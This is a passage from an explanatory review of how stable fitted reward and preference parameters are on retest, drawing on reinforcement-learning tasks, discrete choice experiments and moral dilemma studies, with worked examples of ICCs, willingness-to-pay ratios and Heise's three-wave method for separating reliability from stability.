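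In a fourth study, ten people each played four blocks of the highway game in a brain scanner, with each block lasting about nine minutes. Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024), in *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, inferred a single reward per person from all four blocks and compared it with brain activity. Inferring one reward per block would have given them four estimates per person.

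The two larger data sets would allow a similar split. Laboratory participants in the crossing game played two 20-minute blocks with a five-minute break, and each highway driver completed between 44 and 168 episodes. The data from both games are public, so an analyst could run a split-half comparison to measure the noise from short records. Testing whether a person's reward lasts for weeks would require bringing the participants back.

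## How stable are fitted reward parameters in repeated laboratory tasks?

Psychologists who study learning have run the kind of retest that is missing from the road-game studies. Their participants repeatedly choose between options such as slot machines, then return days or weeks later to do the same task. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so analysts don't have to infer the reward. Instead, they estimate how quickly each person learns and how strongly the payoffs affect that person's choices.

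### A known payoff and an unknown weight

The standard model gives each option an estimated value Q and adjusts it after every outcome:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff − old Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one outcome moves the estimate. The probability of choosing an option grows with exp(β × Q), which is the exponential rule from IRL with β in place of 1/σ. Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.3 wins 1 point twice on the left machine and has never tried the right one. The left machine's value rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.51. The probability that this person picks the left machine next is 93% if β is 5 and 62% if β is 1.

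Some researchers drop β and multiply the payoff by a "reward sensitivity" instead. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, point out that the two versions have essentially the same effect on choices. So, as with driver A's weights, we cannot tell from the choices whether someone cares more about points or chooses less noisily. Below, "reward sensitivity" refers to both versions.

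IRL uses the same choice rule, so it should face the same problems with short records, practice and fitting methods. But these studies estimate only one or two weights on a payoff the analyst already knows, whereas IRL has to determine which features of a situation matter. Participants in these studies are also still learning what each option pays, while most IRL methods assume that demonstrators already know how their environment works. A fitted parameter may therefore change between sessions because participants learned differently the second time, even if they wanted the same things.

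### The same choices, fitted in three ways

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, tested two groups twice, five weeks apart. One group of 69 people made 160 choices between pairs of pictures, where the better picture gave the better outcome 70% or 80% of the time. The other group, of 47 people, made 250 choices between two shapes, and the better shape changed several times without warning.

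The researchers fitted every session in three ways, first fitting each person alone, then adding a prior based on the whole group, and finally using a hierarchical model, which estimates the group and its members together. They also simulated 100 people whose parameters never changed. The table gives the ICC of reward sensitivity between the two sessions.

| Fitting method | Pictures, real people | Pictures, simulated people | Changing shapes, real people |
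|---|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| With a group prior | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Estimates of reward sensitivity were barely repeatable when the researchers fitted each person separately. Fitting the same choices with a hierarchical model, which also uses information about the group, raised the ICC to 0.42 and 0.61, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst fitted the model. Learning rates were mostly less stable. Their ICCs under the hierarchical model were 0.22 with the pictures. With the changing shapes, the ICC was 0.56 for learning from losses but 0.01 for learning from gains.

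In the picture task, the share of choices that people repeated after a good outcome was more reliable than reward sensitivity, with an ICC of 0.53. This measure is much cruder and requires no model.

Schaaf and colleagues conclude that their participants' way of learning changed over the five weeks, because parameter estimates were much more consistent between sessions for simulated participants than for real ones. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model describes learning correctly and that real people differ from one another as much as the simulated participants did. The researchers based the simulated differences on fitted estimates, so if noise exaggerated those differences, the simulated ICCs would be too high.

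In the road games, researchers trained a separate reward for each person, a method closest to the one in the first row of the table. The comparison is loose because neural networks have other safeguards against overfitting. Still, a retest of those rewards could give a poor result purely because of how the researchers fitted them.

### Fitting both sessions together

A joint model fits both sessions at once, rather than fitting a hierarchical model to each, and estimates the correlation between them as part of the model. In the four-option game that Mkrtchian and colleagues ran twice, two weeks apart, joint modelling raised most of the reliability estimates considerably.

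| Parameter | Sessions fitted separately (ICC) | Joint model (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Learning rate, rewards | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Learning rate, punishments | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Lapse (random responding) | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The joint estimate for the lapse parameter has a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.68, so the data provide almost no information about its stability. The parameter varied little between participants in the first session, and the model recovered it poorly from simulated choices.

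Pike and colleagues found a similar gain on a larger scale. They gave five tasks to 548 people online, 115 of whom repeated the tasks two weeks later. Average reliability across parameters was 0.426 when the researchers fitted the sessions separately and 0.635 when they used a joint model.

One task did not benefit. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots that indicated which of two slot machines was plugged in. A correct answer won 30% of the time on one machine and 10% on the other, and the model estimated how far this difference biased people's answers. Three of the model's four parameters had a reliability of zero whichever method the researchers used. The fit recovered three of the four parameters very well from simulated data, so poor recovery can explain at most one of these zeros, and good recovery does not guarantee that a parameter will repeat in people.

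The higher figures from joint models estimate how stable the parameters would look without the noise in each estimate. A researcher with one session per person still has the noisier estimates, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them.

Reliability estimates also depend on how the analyst calculates them from a joint model. Waltmann and colleagues retested 40 people after a week on a task with changing payoffs, and analysed 38 of them. The rate of correct choices had an ICC of 0.42 when they modelled the sessions separately, 0.66 when they modelled the sessions jointly and correlated the individual estimates, and 0.53 when they used the variances inside the joint model. In 500 simulated data sets with known correlations between sessions, separate models underestimated the correlations, individual estimates from joint models somewhat overestimated them, and the variances inside the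 joint model showed no clear bias.

Joint fitting doesn't always help. When Schaaf and colleagues tried it, the correlation for reward sensitivity fell from 0.46 to 0.44 in the picture task but rose from 0.52 to 0.59 with the changing shapes.

### Practice and ceilings

People remember the task, so a second session always differs somewhat from the first. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, show how much this can reduce the reliability of fitted parameters. They measured people's tendency to act when they can win something and to hold still when they might lose something. Participants saw robots on a conveyor belt and had to learn, for each type of robot, whether to press a key or do nothing. Some robots offered a chance to win points, and others carried a risk of losing them.

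In the first experiment, 103 people saw each of eight robot types 30 times, then repeated the task 3, 14 and 28 days later. They answered correctly 85% of the time in the first session and nearly always from the second session on. Many had probably worked out that the robots came in matching pairs, so they could infer the answer for one from the answer for the other.

Reward and punishment sensitivity almost tripled between the first two sessions, but people mostly kept their rank order, with average correlations of 0.90 and 0.97. The parameters that describe learning and bias were much less reliable. The lowest reliability Zorowitz and colleagues report is 0.379, and the learning rate for rewards and the bias towards acting for rewards both had a reliability of 0.40, averaged over pairs of sessions. Someone who knows the answer after two or three tries makes very few choices that could reveal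 a learning rate or a bias.

The paper also reports ICCs of 0.65 to 0.69 for its least stable parameters and describes them as good, but it calculates them differently from ordinary ICCs. In the model, one session's value is the person's average minus a deviation, and the other session's value is the average plus the same deviation. The coefficient is the variance of the averages divided by the sum of the variances of the averages and the deviations. If a parameter does not repeat at all, these two variances are equal, so the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0. On the usual scale, 0.65 and 0.69 correspond to about 0.30 and 0.38, which are much closer to the rank correlations.

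For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 110 new people and showed them 24 types of robot, only 8 to 12 times each. The types no longer came in predictable sets. Accuracy was 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and few people reached the ceiling. The average correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.85 for the learning rate for rewards and from 0.40 to 0.71 for the bias towards acting. The task still had 240 trials, so its length cannot explain the improvement. But the researchers also changed the colours and the timing, so the new set of robots may not be the only cause.

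Ceiling effects should cause the same problem in IRL. If a road has one obviously right way to drive it and every driver finds it, the recordings will contain little information about how drivers differ.

Practice can also make a measurement more stable. Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, analysed 9,729 runs of a phone game by 384 people, who could each play up to 31 runs of 150 choices. Reward sensitivity rose as people played more. Single runs predicted a player's typical parameters poorly at first, then improved until about the seventh run. *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* describes a similar improvement in young people tested about every nine months. Their parameters correlated at only 0.11 to 0.48 across the first three sessions and more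 strongly across the last two, although by then the participants were also older. A study with just two sessions therefore measures people when practice is changing their parameters most.

The phone game results also suggest how much more data would help. Reward sensitivity had an ICC of about 0.34 for a single run. If all runs were equally reliable, the average of seven would have a reliability of about 0.78. Seven runs take 1,050 choices, and spreading them over several days instead of one long session averages out a player's good and bad days as well as the noise in each run.

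### Tasks with nothing to learn

The most stable parameters come from a task that gives people all the information they need to choose. Mkrtchian and colleagues asked participants to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of two stated outcomes. The researchers adjusted the offers until each person found the two options about equally attractive, because choices between such options are the most informative about preferences. Sensitivity to the difference in value had an ICC of 0.80, risk aversion 0.78 and loss aversion 0.68. Loss aversion is the weight on losses relative to gains, so it does not depend on the scale of the weights.

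Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second, which compares the gambling task with the learning game more directly. In the gambling task, the model gave the options people chose an average probability of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. It did worse with other people's parameters or with the group average. In the learning game, which had four options, the average probability was 42%, where guessing would give 25%. A person's own parameters predicted better there than other people's did, but no better than the group average. Parameters with an ICC of around 0.5 can therefore be of very little use for predicting one person's behaviour.

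The phone game also has a trade-off weight, which describes how players weighed the points at stake on each option, which they could see, against the chances of winning, which they had to learn. Its ICC was only 0.40. The weight was 0.98 or higher in half of the runs, on a scale that ends at 1, so most players' weights were too similar to tell the players apart.

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to IRL because the researchers did not know the payoffs. They asked 72 people to rate and choose between everyday rewards, punishments and efforts, such as getting a chocolate cookie or walking up five flights of stairs. They then used a model to infer a hidden value for each item from the ratings and choices together. Over four weeks, the test-retest ICC of people's average values was 0.69 for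 rewards, 0.57 for punishments and 0.53 for efforts.

Like reward weights, these values have no natural unit, so the prior determines their scale. Some of the stability may therefore come from raters' habits, such as always using the ends of the rating scale.

The same people also squeezed a handgrip for money, and the weight they put on the money had an ICC of 0.55. If both tasks measured the same sensitivity to reward, their reliabilities would imply a correlation of about 0.62. The actual correlation was −0.11, not distinguishable from zero. Pike and colleagues found only slightly more agreement across their five tasks. The strongest correlation between two tasks' sensitivity parameters was 0.23, or 0.35 under a joint model.

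The same kind of parameter can be more stable in one task than in another. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* retested people after six weeks on how strongly estimated values guided their choices. The ICC was 0.47 in two of the tasks and 0.11 in a third. A reward weight that stays similar each time a person drives on one road may therefore reliably describe how they drive there but still be a poor guide to what they want elsewhere.

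## How stable are tastes and willingness to pay in discrete choice experiments?

In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few attributes, such as price and quality. The analyst uses these choices to infer how much weight people put on each attribute. DCEs are closer to IRL than the slot-machine tasks are, because the analyst has to infer the weights on several features and participants don't have to learn how rewarding each option is. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) calls DCEs the most common method for quantifying the preferences of patients, the public and health professionals.

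Most researchers run such a survey only once. *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*, a review of health studies in which people weigh fairness against efficiency, found that only 10 of 122 had assessed reliability. But several teams have asked the same people the same questions again, two weeks to two years later.

### A choice between three wind power programmes

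Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked people in central Germany how wind power should develop in their region. Each person answered five questions like this one:

| | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of wind farms | Large | Small | Large |
| Maximum height of turbines | 200 m | 110 m | 110 m |
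| Loss of red kites (a bird of prey) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Minimum distance from homes | 750 m | 1,100 m | 1,500 m |
| Monthly surcharge on the power bill | €0 | €6 | €1 |

The fitted model gave a weight of 0.597 to cutting the loss of red kites from 10% to 5%, 0.416 to moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away, and −0.223 to each euro of surcharge. Adding each programme's weights gives −0.44 for programme B and 0.09 for programme C. The exponential choice rule predicts that 63% of the people who pick one of these two will pick C. Programme A is harder to predict because people differed greatly in whether they would pay for any restrictions at all, and the model has a separate term for this.

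Willingness to pay (WTP) is the surcharge that would cancel the benefit of an improvement. For the red kites it is 0.597 / 0.223, or about €2.68 a month. Like the ratio of a driver's gap weight to speed weight, WTP does not depend on scale, which is how consistently people's choices follow the fitted values.

*Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* (Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh) lists three levels at which a retest can look for stability: identical choices, equal weights and equal WTP. If everyone repeats every choice, the weights will be equal, and if the weights are equal, so is the WTP. But WTP can be equal when the weights differ, and the weights can be equal when some choices differ.

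### Changing answers without changing tastes

People can change many of their answers even if their tastes stay the same. The table shows the model's predictions for the choice between programmes B and C if a person's two answers are independent. The second and third rows describe people who choose more consistently. The WTP for red kites is €2.68 in every row.

| Weights | Chance of choosing C | Chance of giving the same answer twice |
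|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 63% | 53% |
| Doubled | 74% | 62% |
| Four times as large | 89% | 81% |

Out of 1,000 people like those in the first row, about 629 would choose C in each survey, but about 467 would switch between surveys, half to C and half away from it. An analyst who fitted the two surveys separately would still get the same weights.

Liebe and colleagues repeated their survey with 172 people after eleven months, and 59% of the 860 choices among a free programme and two paid ones were identical. Given how popular each programme was, 34% would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38. Switches between the two paid programmes nearly balanced, with 73 from B to C and 68 from C to B, as one would expect from noise. However, a quarter of all answers moved between the free programme and a paid one, so people were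 not very firm about whether they would pay.

Other retests cover health and the environment. Skjoldborg, Lauridsen and Junker interviewed patients with rheumatoid arthritis three times about drug treatments (*Reliability of the Discrete Choice Experiment at the Input and Output Level*). Gamper, Holzner and colleagues asked 300 Germans and 305 French people to choose between health states that matter to cancer patients (*Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*). Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues studied the value of natural areas (*Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, 2014). Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet asked Swiss households about removing traces of medicines and pesticides from rivers and lakes, and 131 people answered all three surveys (*Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests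 of Discrete Choice Experiment*, 2016). Matthews and colleagues had 387 people rank six ways of managing a New Zealand beach, three times in six months.

| Subject | Time between surveys | Options | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health states, Germany | 4–6 weeks | 2 | 80% |
| Health states, France | 4–6 weeks | 2 | 71% |
| Arthritis treatment | Three interviews in 4 months | 2 | 79% (1,316 of 1,661, first to second) |
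| Water pollution | 6 months | 3 | 63% |
| Water pollution | 24 months | 3 | 59% |
| Wind power | 11 months | 3 | 59% |
| Natural areas | 1 year | 3 | 57% |
| Beach erosion | 3 months | 6, ranked | 29% |

Guessing would match half the time with two options, a third of the time with three, and a sixth of the time with six ranks. Much of the difference between the health and environmental studies may therefore come from the number of options. The health studies also used shorter intervals.

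Brouwer and colleagues showed 250 people the first question again later in the same survey, and only 80% gave the same answer. Tastes can hardly change in a few minutes, so about half of the disagreement after six months was probably present from the start. Agreement then fell by only another 4 percentage points over the next year and a half, which does not look like a steady drift in tastes.

If noise causes most of the switching, people should switch more often when the options are almost equally attractive. Mørkbak and Olsen found this pattern in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, where 25 people chose between bags of apples twice, two weeks apart, and had to buy the apples they chose in one randomly drawn question. Brouwer and colleagues also found that people repeated an answer more often if they had felt certain about it.

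### A test that allows the noise to change

Two surveys can give different weights just because the scale has changed. Swait and Louviere published a test in 1993 that allows for this. The analyst first fits each survey separately. The analyst then fits one set of weights to both surveys, with a free multiplier on all the weights in the second to absorb any change in scale. If the shared weights fit much worse than the separate ones, the relative weights have changed. If they fit about as well, the analyst then tests whether the multiplier differs from 1.

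The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the recorded choices. Values closer to zero are better. Liebe and colleagues obtained these:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each survey | −1,406.43 |
| Shared weights, multiplied by 1.08 in the second survey | −1,444.13 |
| Shared weights, no multiplier | −1,444.31 |

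The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, 2 × (1,444.13 − 1,406.43) = 75.4. The separate models have ten more free parameters, so they would fit somewhat better even if nothing had changed, but the statistic would then exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. Liebe and colleagues therefore conclude that the weights changed, even after allowing for scale.

They also interpret the multiplier of 1.08 as a small learning effect and report that it differs significantly from 1, but their log-likelihoods do not support this. Adding the multiplier improved the log-likelihood by only 0.18, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 0.36, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

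The rejection of equal weights is surprising too, because no estimate differs between the two surveys by more than 1.8 standard errors. The cause may be the term for people's general willingness to pay for restrictions. Its spread was 3.76 in the first survey and 4.47 in the second, but only 2.92 in the combined model. This could happen if the combined model gave each person one fixed willingness for both surveys, while the separate models let it change. The test would then have detected people switching between the free and paid programmes rather than a change in how much they cared about birds or distance.

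The other studies had mixed results on whether the weights stayed the same. Schaafsma and colleagues found that both the weights and the scale had changed after a year. Brouwer and colleagues made five comparisons over periods of up to two years and rejected equal weights in only one of them. Mørkbak and Olsen found no difference in weights or noise, but with only 25 people they could have detected only a large difference, so their result is weak evidence of stability.

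Matthews and colleagues rejected equal weights for their full group of 387 people, with a test statistic of 121. For the 180 who said in the first survey that they were fairly or completely sure of their choices, the statistic was 26, which was not significant. This subgroup was 47% as large as the full group, so its size alone would not explain such a large drop. People who are sure of their choices seem to have more stable weights, although another test suggested that the spread of tastes within this subgroup still changed.

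### Stable attributes, unstable policies

Liebe and colleagues compared eight WTP values and found a significant change in one. The amount people would pay to move turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away fell from €1.90 to €0.93 a month. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is about a one in three chance of at least one false positive. The other seven values may still have changed. WTP for protecting red kites fell by 26%, from €2.76 to €2.03, but the study could not have distinguished a drop of this size from chance, because the first estimate had a 95% interval from €1.58 to €3.95. Skjoldborg and colleagues used an equally lenient standard when they judged WTP for arthritis treatment to be reliable because the intervals overlapped.

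Small changes can also add up. In the study by Schaafsma and colleagues, the WTP for single attributes differed between years only at the 10% level, but the WTP for whole policies could differ significantly. Suppose a policy improves four attributes, and the WTP for each falls by €5 with a standard error of €3. None of these changes is significant at the 5% level. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the value of the policy falls by €20 with a standard error of only €6, which is highly significant. A government using the survey to choose a policy needs the total, so checking each attribute separately is not enough.

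Health researchers also use choices to value states of health, usually on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Gamper and colleagues found ICCs above 0.79 for these values, but the mean differences between the two surveys were 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France. They advise accounting for these shifts when deciding how small a difference in health is meaningful.

Brouwer and colleagues estimated WTP from the choices and also asked people directly for the most they would pay to reduce the environmental risk to a low level throughout Switzerland. The amounts are in Swiss francs per household per year.

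| Method and group | First survey | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, 131 people in all three surveys | 103 | 77 | 87 |
| Choices, 304 people in the first two | 106 | 141 | – |
| Choices, 245 people in the first and third | 107 | – | 87 |
| Direct question, 69 people in all three surveys | 103 | 96 | 84 |

They conclude that the directly stated amounts were stable and the choice-based ones were not. But over two years, the stated amounts fell by 18% and the choice-based ones by 15% in the group that answered all three surveys. The stated amounts passed the stability test partly because the sample was small. The choice-based amounts showed the clearest sign of instability after six months, when they had fallen by a quarter in one group but risen by a third in a larger group that included it.

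Answers to the direct question were not independent of the choices either. In the third survey, people who answered it before making any choices gave an average of 157 francs, compared with 95 francs for those who answered it afterwards. The stated amounts also tended to follow the price of the option people picked in the last choice question. Everyone saw the same prices in every survey, which may have helped keep the stated amounts similar. *Stability of willingness to pay* (2024) also found stable amounts over time in a dental study, where people stated their WTP using a card listing amounts.

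### When the weight on cost is close to zero

WTP can be unstable even when the weights are not, because it is a ratio of weights. Suppose an improvement has a weight of 0.5, known exactly, and the cost weight has a standard error of 0.04. If the cost weight is −0.25, the WTP is €2, and moving the cost weight by one standard error in either direction gives €1.72 or €2.38. If the cost weight is −0.05, the WTP is €10, and the same shifts give €5.56 or €50. An upward error of more than 0.05 would make the cost weight positive and the WTP negative.

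The same problem arises when people differ in how much they mind paying. In the first survey by Brouwer and colleagues, the cost weight averaged −0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.028 across people. Their model assumes a normal distribution, so it implies that about a third of people would rather pay more than less. It also gives some people cost weights just below zero. Someone with a cost weight of −0.0001 and an average weight on low environmental risk would be willing to pay over 10,000 francs a year. A few such people can dominate average willingness to pay, which in theory has no finite value.

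One remedy is to make WTP itself the quantity to estimate:

value of an option = λ × (WTP for its attributes − its cost)

λ combines the scale with the weight on money, and the analyst can require it to be positive. Brouwer and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues used this form for their WTP estimates. It avoids dividing by an estimate near zero, but it doesn't add information missing from the choices. In the beach study, average WTP for restored dunes was 88 New Zealand dollars in the first survey (90% interval −132 to 307), 32 in the second and 61 in the third. In all three surveys, people on average favoured dunes and seawalls and opposed building on the headland, so the direction of their preferences was much more stable than the amounts.

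The ratio of a driver's gap weight to their speed weight has the same weakness. If a driver barely cares about speed, the ratio could change a lot from one week to the next while both weights stay almost the same. Dividing by a weight that is large for every driver would be safer.

### Why answers change

If people learn what they want by answering, they should choose less noisily in later surveys and repeat more of their answers. Matthews and colleagues ran a third survey partly to test this. People gave 29% of the options the same rank in the first and second surveys, and 28% in the second and third, so consistency did not improve. Brouwer and colleagues found no significant change in scale either. However, Matthews and colleagues point out that learning may require feedback, and nobody in these surveys experienced the beach they had chosen.

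People who remember their earlier answers and repeat them would look more stable than they are. Mørkbak and Olsen placed their twelve choices near the end of a questionnaire with 127 questions, and few participants seemed able to remember their answers two weeks later. In an earlier study that Liebe and colleagues review, students chose between treatments for knee injuries. They repeated 86% of their choices both when asked again immediately and after two weeks. If memory had been important, agreement should have dropped as memory faded, so memory is unlikely to explain much of the agreement after six months or a year.

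People may also have no existing preference about turbines or seawalls and form one while answering. Their answers then depend on how the survey presents the question. The effect of question order on how much people said they would pay for clean water fits this explanation well. People can still give similar answers in a retest, because an identical survey may lead them to form similar preferences each time. A retest with the same questions therefore cannot distinguish these preferences from tastes that people already had. Changing the question order or format in the second survey would be a better check.

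Finally, changes in people's circumstances had no clear effect in these studies. The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two wind power surveys. A quarter of the participants said their finances had changed, and 17% felt affected by the crisis, but neither group repeated noticeably fewer choices. Brouwer and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues also found no clear effect of changes in people's personal situation.

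The pandemic was a stronger test of stability. For *Temporal stability of preferences* (2025), Tran, Maris and colleagues surveyed 516 Australians and 710 New Zealanders about COVID-19 vaccines in up to three waves during 2020 and 2021. Their model sorted people into three groups (impatient, price-sensitive and vaccine-hesitant) and allowed them to switch between waves. The probability of staying in the same group throughout was 0.62 in Australia and 0.61 in New Zealand, compared with about 0.17 and 0.21 if people had been assigned to groups at random each time. Tran and colleagues call these preferences stable, although more than a third of people switched at least once. They link the switches to socioeconomic status and to government measures against the virus. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), which covers COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries,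 also found high overall consistency, but particular weights changed, and these changes differed between countries.

Some health preferences changed little over a longer period. Jensen, Sørensen and colleagues compared surveys from 2019 and 2024 in *Stability of Danish Population Health Preferences Over Time*. Danes ranked the dimensions of health in the same order both times, but mobility and self-care gained weight relative to pain and anxiety. Because the surveys used different people, they show that the population's average preferences were fairly stable but can't show whether individuals' preferences were.

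Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, asked people in Flanders which vaccination programmes deserved public money, in December 2019 and again during the April 2020 lockdown. Among the 612 people in both surveys, the weight on preventing deaths fell by about 30%, while the weights on eradicating a disease and on certainty that the vaccine works rose by about 15%. Only the fall was statistically significant. Less noisy choices would have raised all three weights, so a change in scale cannot explain the pattern.

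Luyten and Kessels had expected people to care more about deaths during an emergency. They suggest that daily news of the death toll may have made people less sensitive to deaths, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. They also had no comparison group that repeated the survey in ordinary times. Weights often differ between surveys even without a pandemic, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

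## Has the person changed, or only the estimate?

Suppose fifty drivers drive the same road in two sessions, and their inferred gap weights correlate at 0.60 between sessions. The drivers' preferences could be unchanged, with noisy estimates causing all the disagreement, or the estimates could be perfect and the preferences could have changed. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a report on a large American survey, Smith and Stephenson call this the fundamental problem with retesting, because a retest measures error and true change at the same time.

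### Why two sessions are not enough

Write each estimate as the driver's true weight in that session plus noise. Reliability is then the share of the variance in one session's estimates that comes from the true weights. Unlike the ICC between sessions, this version of reliability does not count real change as noise. Stability is the correlation between the drivers' true weights in one session and their true weights in another. If both sessions are equally reliable, Spearman's attenuation formula gives

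correlation between sessions = reliability × stability

A correlation of 0.60 could therefore come from a reliability of 0.60 and perfect stability, from perfect reliability and a stability of 0.60, or from a combination in between, such as a reliability of 0.80 and a stability of 0.75. Testing more drivers would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations.

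### What a third session adds

Heise published a solution in 1969, in *Separating reliability and stability in test-retest correlation*. It relies on the fact that noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the sessions are, whereas real change builds up over time. If each change is unrelated to earlier ones, the stability from session 1 to session 3 is the product of the stabilities over the two intervals:

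r₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂
r₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃
r₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third removes both stabilities:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose reward estimates from neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.60, and those from the first and third sessions at 0.45. The reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.45 = 0.80. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives a stability of 0.75 per interval, or about 0.56 from the first session to the third. The R function *heise* does this calculation and returns one reliability and three stabilities.

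The method assumes equal reliability in all sessions, unrelated errors, and a Markov process, in which a driver's next weight depends on the present one but not on earlier ones. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In every row, the true stability is 0.75 per interval.

| What really happens | r₁₂, r₂₃, r₁₃ | True reliability | Reliability by the formula | Stabilities by the formula |
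|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.60, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| The first session is noisier | 0.47, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.50, then 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59, 0.75 |
| Each driver has a constant error | 0.65, 0.65, 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Moods vary around a lasting preference | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The first session could be noisier because the drivers are still getting used to the simulator. In that case, the formula gives the right reliability for the middle session but overestimates how much people changed after the first. A constant error could arise if one driver plans less far ahead than the method assumes, which distorts that driver's gap weight in the same way every time. Smith and Stephenson stress that nonrandom errors are common in surveys and sometimes large, so people can repeat a false answer.

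Moods are the hardest case. If a driver has a lasting preference but a new mood every session, the changes in mood don't build up, so the formula treats them as noise. Splitting each session's record in half would help, because both halves share the same mood. Once corrected for their shorter length, the halves would give the true reliability of 0.80.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that minor violations of the Markov assumption can heavily bias the estimates, which can also vary widely between samples, especially when stability is low. With fifty drivers, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.11. Even if the other two correlations were exact, raising this one by a standard error would give a reliability of 0.64, and lowering it by the same amount would give an impossible 1.07.

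### A supplement and a correlation of zero

Brands, Knauth and colleagues (2026), in *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, had reason to expect change between their two sessions. Sixty-three people made 300 choices among four options with drifting payoffs in each of two sessions, three to five days apart. About an hour before one session they drank orange juice with 2 grams of tyrosine, from which the body makes dopamine and other catecholamines, and before the other they drank orange juice with a placebo. Half had the tyrosine first, and nobody knew which drink was which until afterwards.

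In the fitted model, the probability of choosing an option grows with the exponential of

β × (expected payoff + φ × number of other options tried since this one + ρ if it repeats the last choice)

β is the scale, φ measures a taste for exploring neglected options, and ρ measures a habit of repeating choices. Between the two conditions, φ correlated at 0.59 and ρ at 0.65, but β correlated at −0.02. Brands and colleagues think this fits the idea that β mainly reflects a person's state, while φ and ρ are also fairly stable traits. They warn that the figures are not pure retest reliabilities, because the supplement may have affected them.

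Noise in the individual estimates does not obviously explain the zero correlation. The model recovered all its parameters well from simulated choices, and Brands and colleagues estimated the correlation within a joint model, which allows for that noise. The average effect of tyrosine, a slight increase in β, cannot explain it either, because raising everyone's β by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged. To remove the correlation, tyrosine would have to raise low values and lower high ones until the original differences were gone. Its effect may well depend on a person's usual dopamine level, but it would be surprising if it cancelled those differences exactly.

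Practice may have contributed to the drop. The correlation is between β under placebo and β under tyrosine, and half the participants took tyrosine second. If practice raises everyone's β, it raises the tyrosine value for that half and the placebo value for the other half, which lowers the correlation. Practice alone would have to raise β by two standard deviations to bring the correlation to zero, but a smaller rise could explain part of the drop.

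Other studies also count against the idea that β is mostly a passing state. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' similar four-option game, reward sensitivity, which plays the same role as β, correlated at 0.68 over two weeks in a joint model. β may have been mostly a passing state in these two sessions, but that does not seem to be true in general. A control group that drank the placebo twice would show whether the tyrosine was responsible.

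The correlations of about 0.6 do not rule out an effect of tyrosine on φ and ρ. When Brands and colleagues let choices before the most recent one also affect the tendency to repeat a choice, the model fitted better, and both parameters were lower on average under tyrosine.

### Different answers to the same dilemma

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Small groups of participants answered the same dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial dilemmas, people changed their answers 10–18% of the time on average, with large differences between people. They changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it.

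A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. It covered 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney decisions, with six dilemmas appearing twice in every session. A typical person departed from their more common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. Six coin flips would give only about 34% on average, because the measure counts whichever answer comes up less often, so a rate of 20% is more than halfway to random answering.

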